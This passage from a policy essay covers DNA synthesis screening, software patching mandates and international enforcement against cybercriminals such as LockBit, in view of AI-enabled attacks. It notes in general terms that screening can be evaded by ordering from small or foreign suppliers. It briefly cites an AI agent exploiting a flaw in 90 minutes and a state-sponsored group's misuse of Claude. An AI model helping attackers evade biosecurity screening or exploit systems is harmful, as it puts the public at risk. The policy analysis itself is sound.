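An attacker can also evade national screening rules by ordering DNA from abroad. By IFP's count, 25% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. If every American and European company screened, 36% of companies would be covered, well below the level at which IFP's model shows much benefit. Adding China would raise coverage to 69%.

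An older, more reassuring estimate from NTI puts the consortium's members, some of them Chinese, at about 80% of the world market, so that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. But market share is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker can choose a small company. His chances of avoiding screening depend on how many suppliers don't screen orders and how easily he can find one.

Several governments are also moving toward DNA synthesis screening. Britain issued guidance in October 2024, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. The EU's Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory. An international standard on DNA synthesis also includes screening.

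American customers may influence foreign suppliers more than American diplomats do. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening so they can sell in the United States. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. This is one company's account, but any supplier with many American customers could plausibly have the same incentive.

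DNA suppliers are easier to regulate through trade than AI developers. Once a foreign developer publishes a model for free, people can copy it indefinitely, whereas a DNA company must make and ship every order. If the company begins screening next year, its earlier sales won't help anyone get a new order past the screening.

### Patching as policy

In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent to DNA screening is removing the weaknesses that attacks depend on. A government can do this without knowing who the attackers are, where they live or which model they use, because the people it regulates are in its own country. In 2021, for example, CISA gave federal civilian agencies binding deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

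Such an order shows the problem with putting the whole duty on computer owners. A federal department has the staff to carry it out, but the clinic with one part-time technician does not. Fining the clinic for every late update would punish a likely victim and leave it with less money for repairs.

Stout's least-cost argument fits software makers better than it fits AI hosts or clinics. A company that repairs a flaw once can protect all its customers, provided the update installs automatically and doesn't break anything. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach by requiring makers of connected products to deal with security flaws throughout a product's support period. Most of its obligations are due to apply from December 2027. Foreign makers must comply to sell in Europe and, unlike attackers, they usually do.

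The Act will not help a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner whose maker has gone out of business. For many small hospitals and councils, public money is probably the only realistic way to pay for replacing or isolating old equipment.

### Catching people abroad

Ynetnews reported that Grindlinger wanted "aggressive backend enforcement" against offenders. He did not say how the authorities would catch offenders in a foreign country. For that, authorities mainly have to rely on extradition, sanctions and seizing criminals' equipment.

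All three featured in the campaign against LockBit, a gang that rented out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2024 British, American and other police forces seized its website and many of its servers. The gang had a new site running within days. But the operation gave police a lot of information about its members and customers, and by May Britain's National Crime Agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks there had fallen by 73%. Some customers may have moved to other gangs, so total ransomware attacks may have fallen much less.

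Extradition depended on where the suspects were. Israel arrested an alleged LockBit developer, Rostislav Panev, in August 2024 and sent him to the United States the following March. American prosecutors also charged the gang's alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, but he is Russian, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him instead. Sanctions can freeze any assets he has in those countries and make it legally risky for victims to pay him. Discouraging payment reduces a criminal's income, but it also leaves victims such as hospitals with fewer ways to recover their files.

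These measures rarely deny anyone the ability to attack, but they can make attacks harder and offenders more visible. They work best against people who need money, partners or foreign travel. They are also slow. Panev's extradition took about seven months, while the AI agent in Argentina found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

AI may make some of this work harder. A gang that uses agents needs fewer human accomplices, so the police have fewer people to arrest or turn into informants. If software can rebuild the gang's servers automatically, seizing them will disrupt the gang for less time. But criminals who use hosted models leave records that the hosting company can give to investigators.

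Deterrence is weakest against attackers who work for a government. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but it had no realistic way to arrest them in China. A state can pay its hackers' salaries, give them computers and protect them from foreign courts, so they don't depend on ransom payments or rented servers. Anthropic closed the accounts of the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025, but prosecutors would have had little chance of bringing its members to trial.
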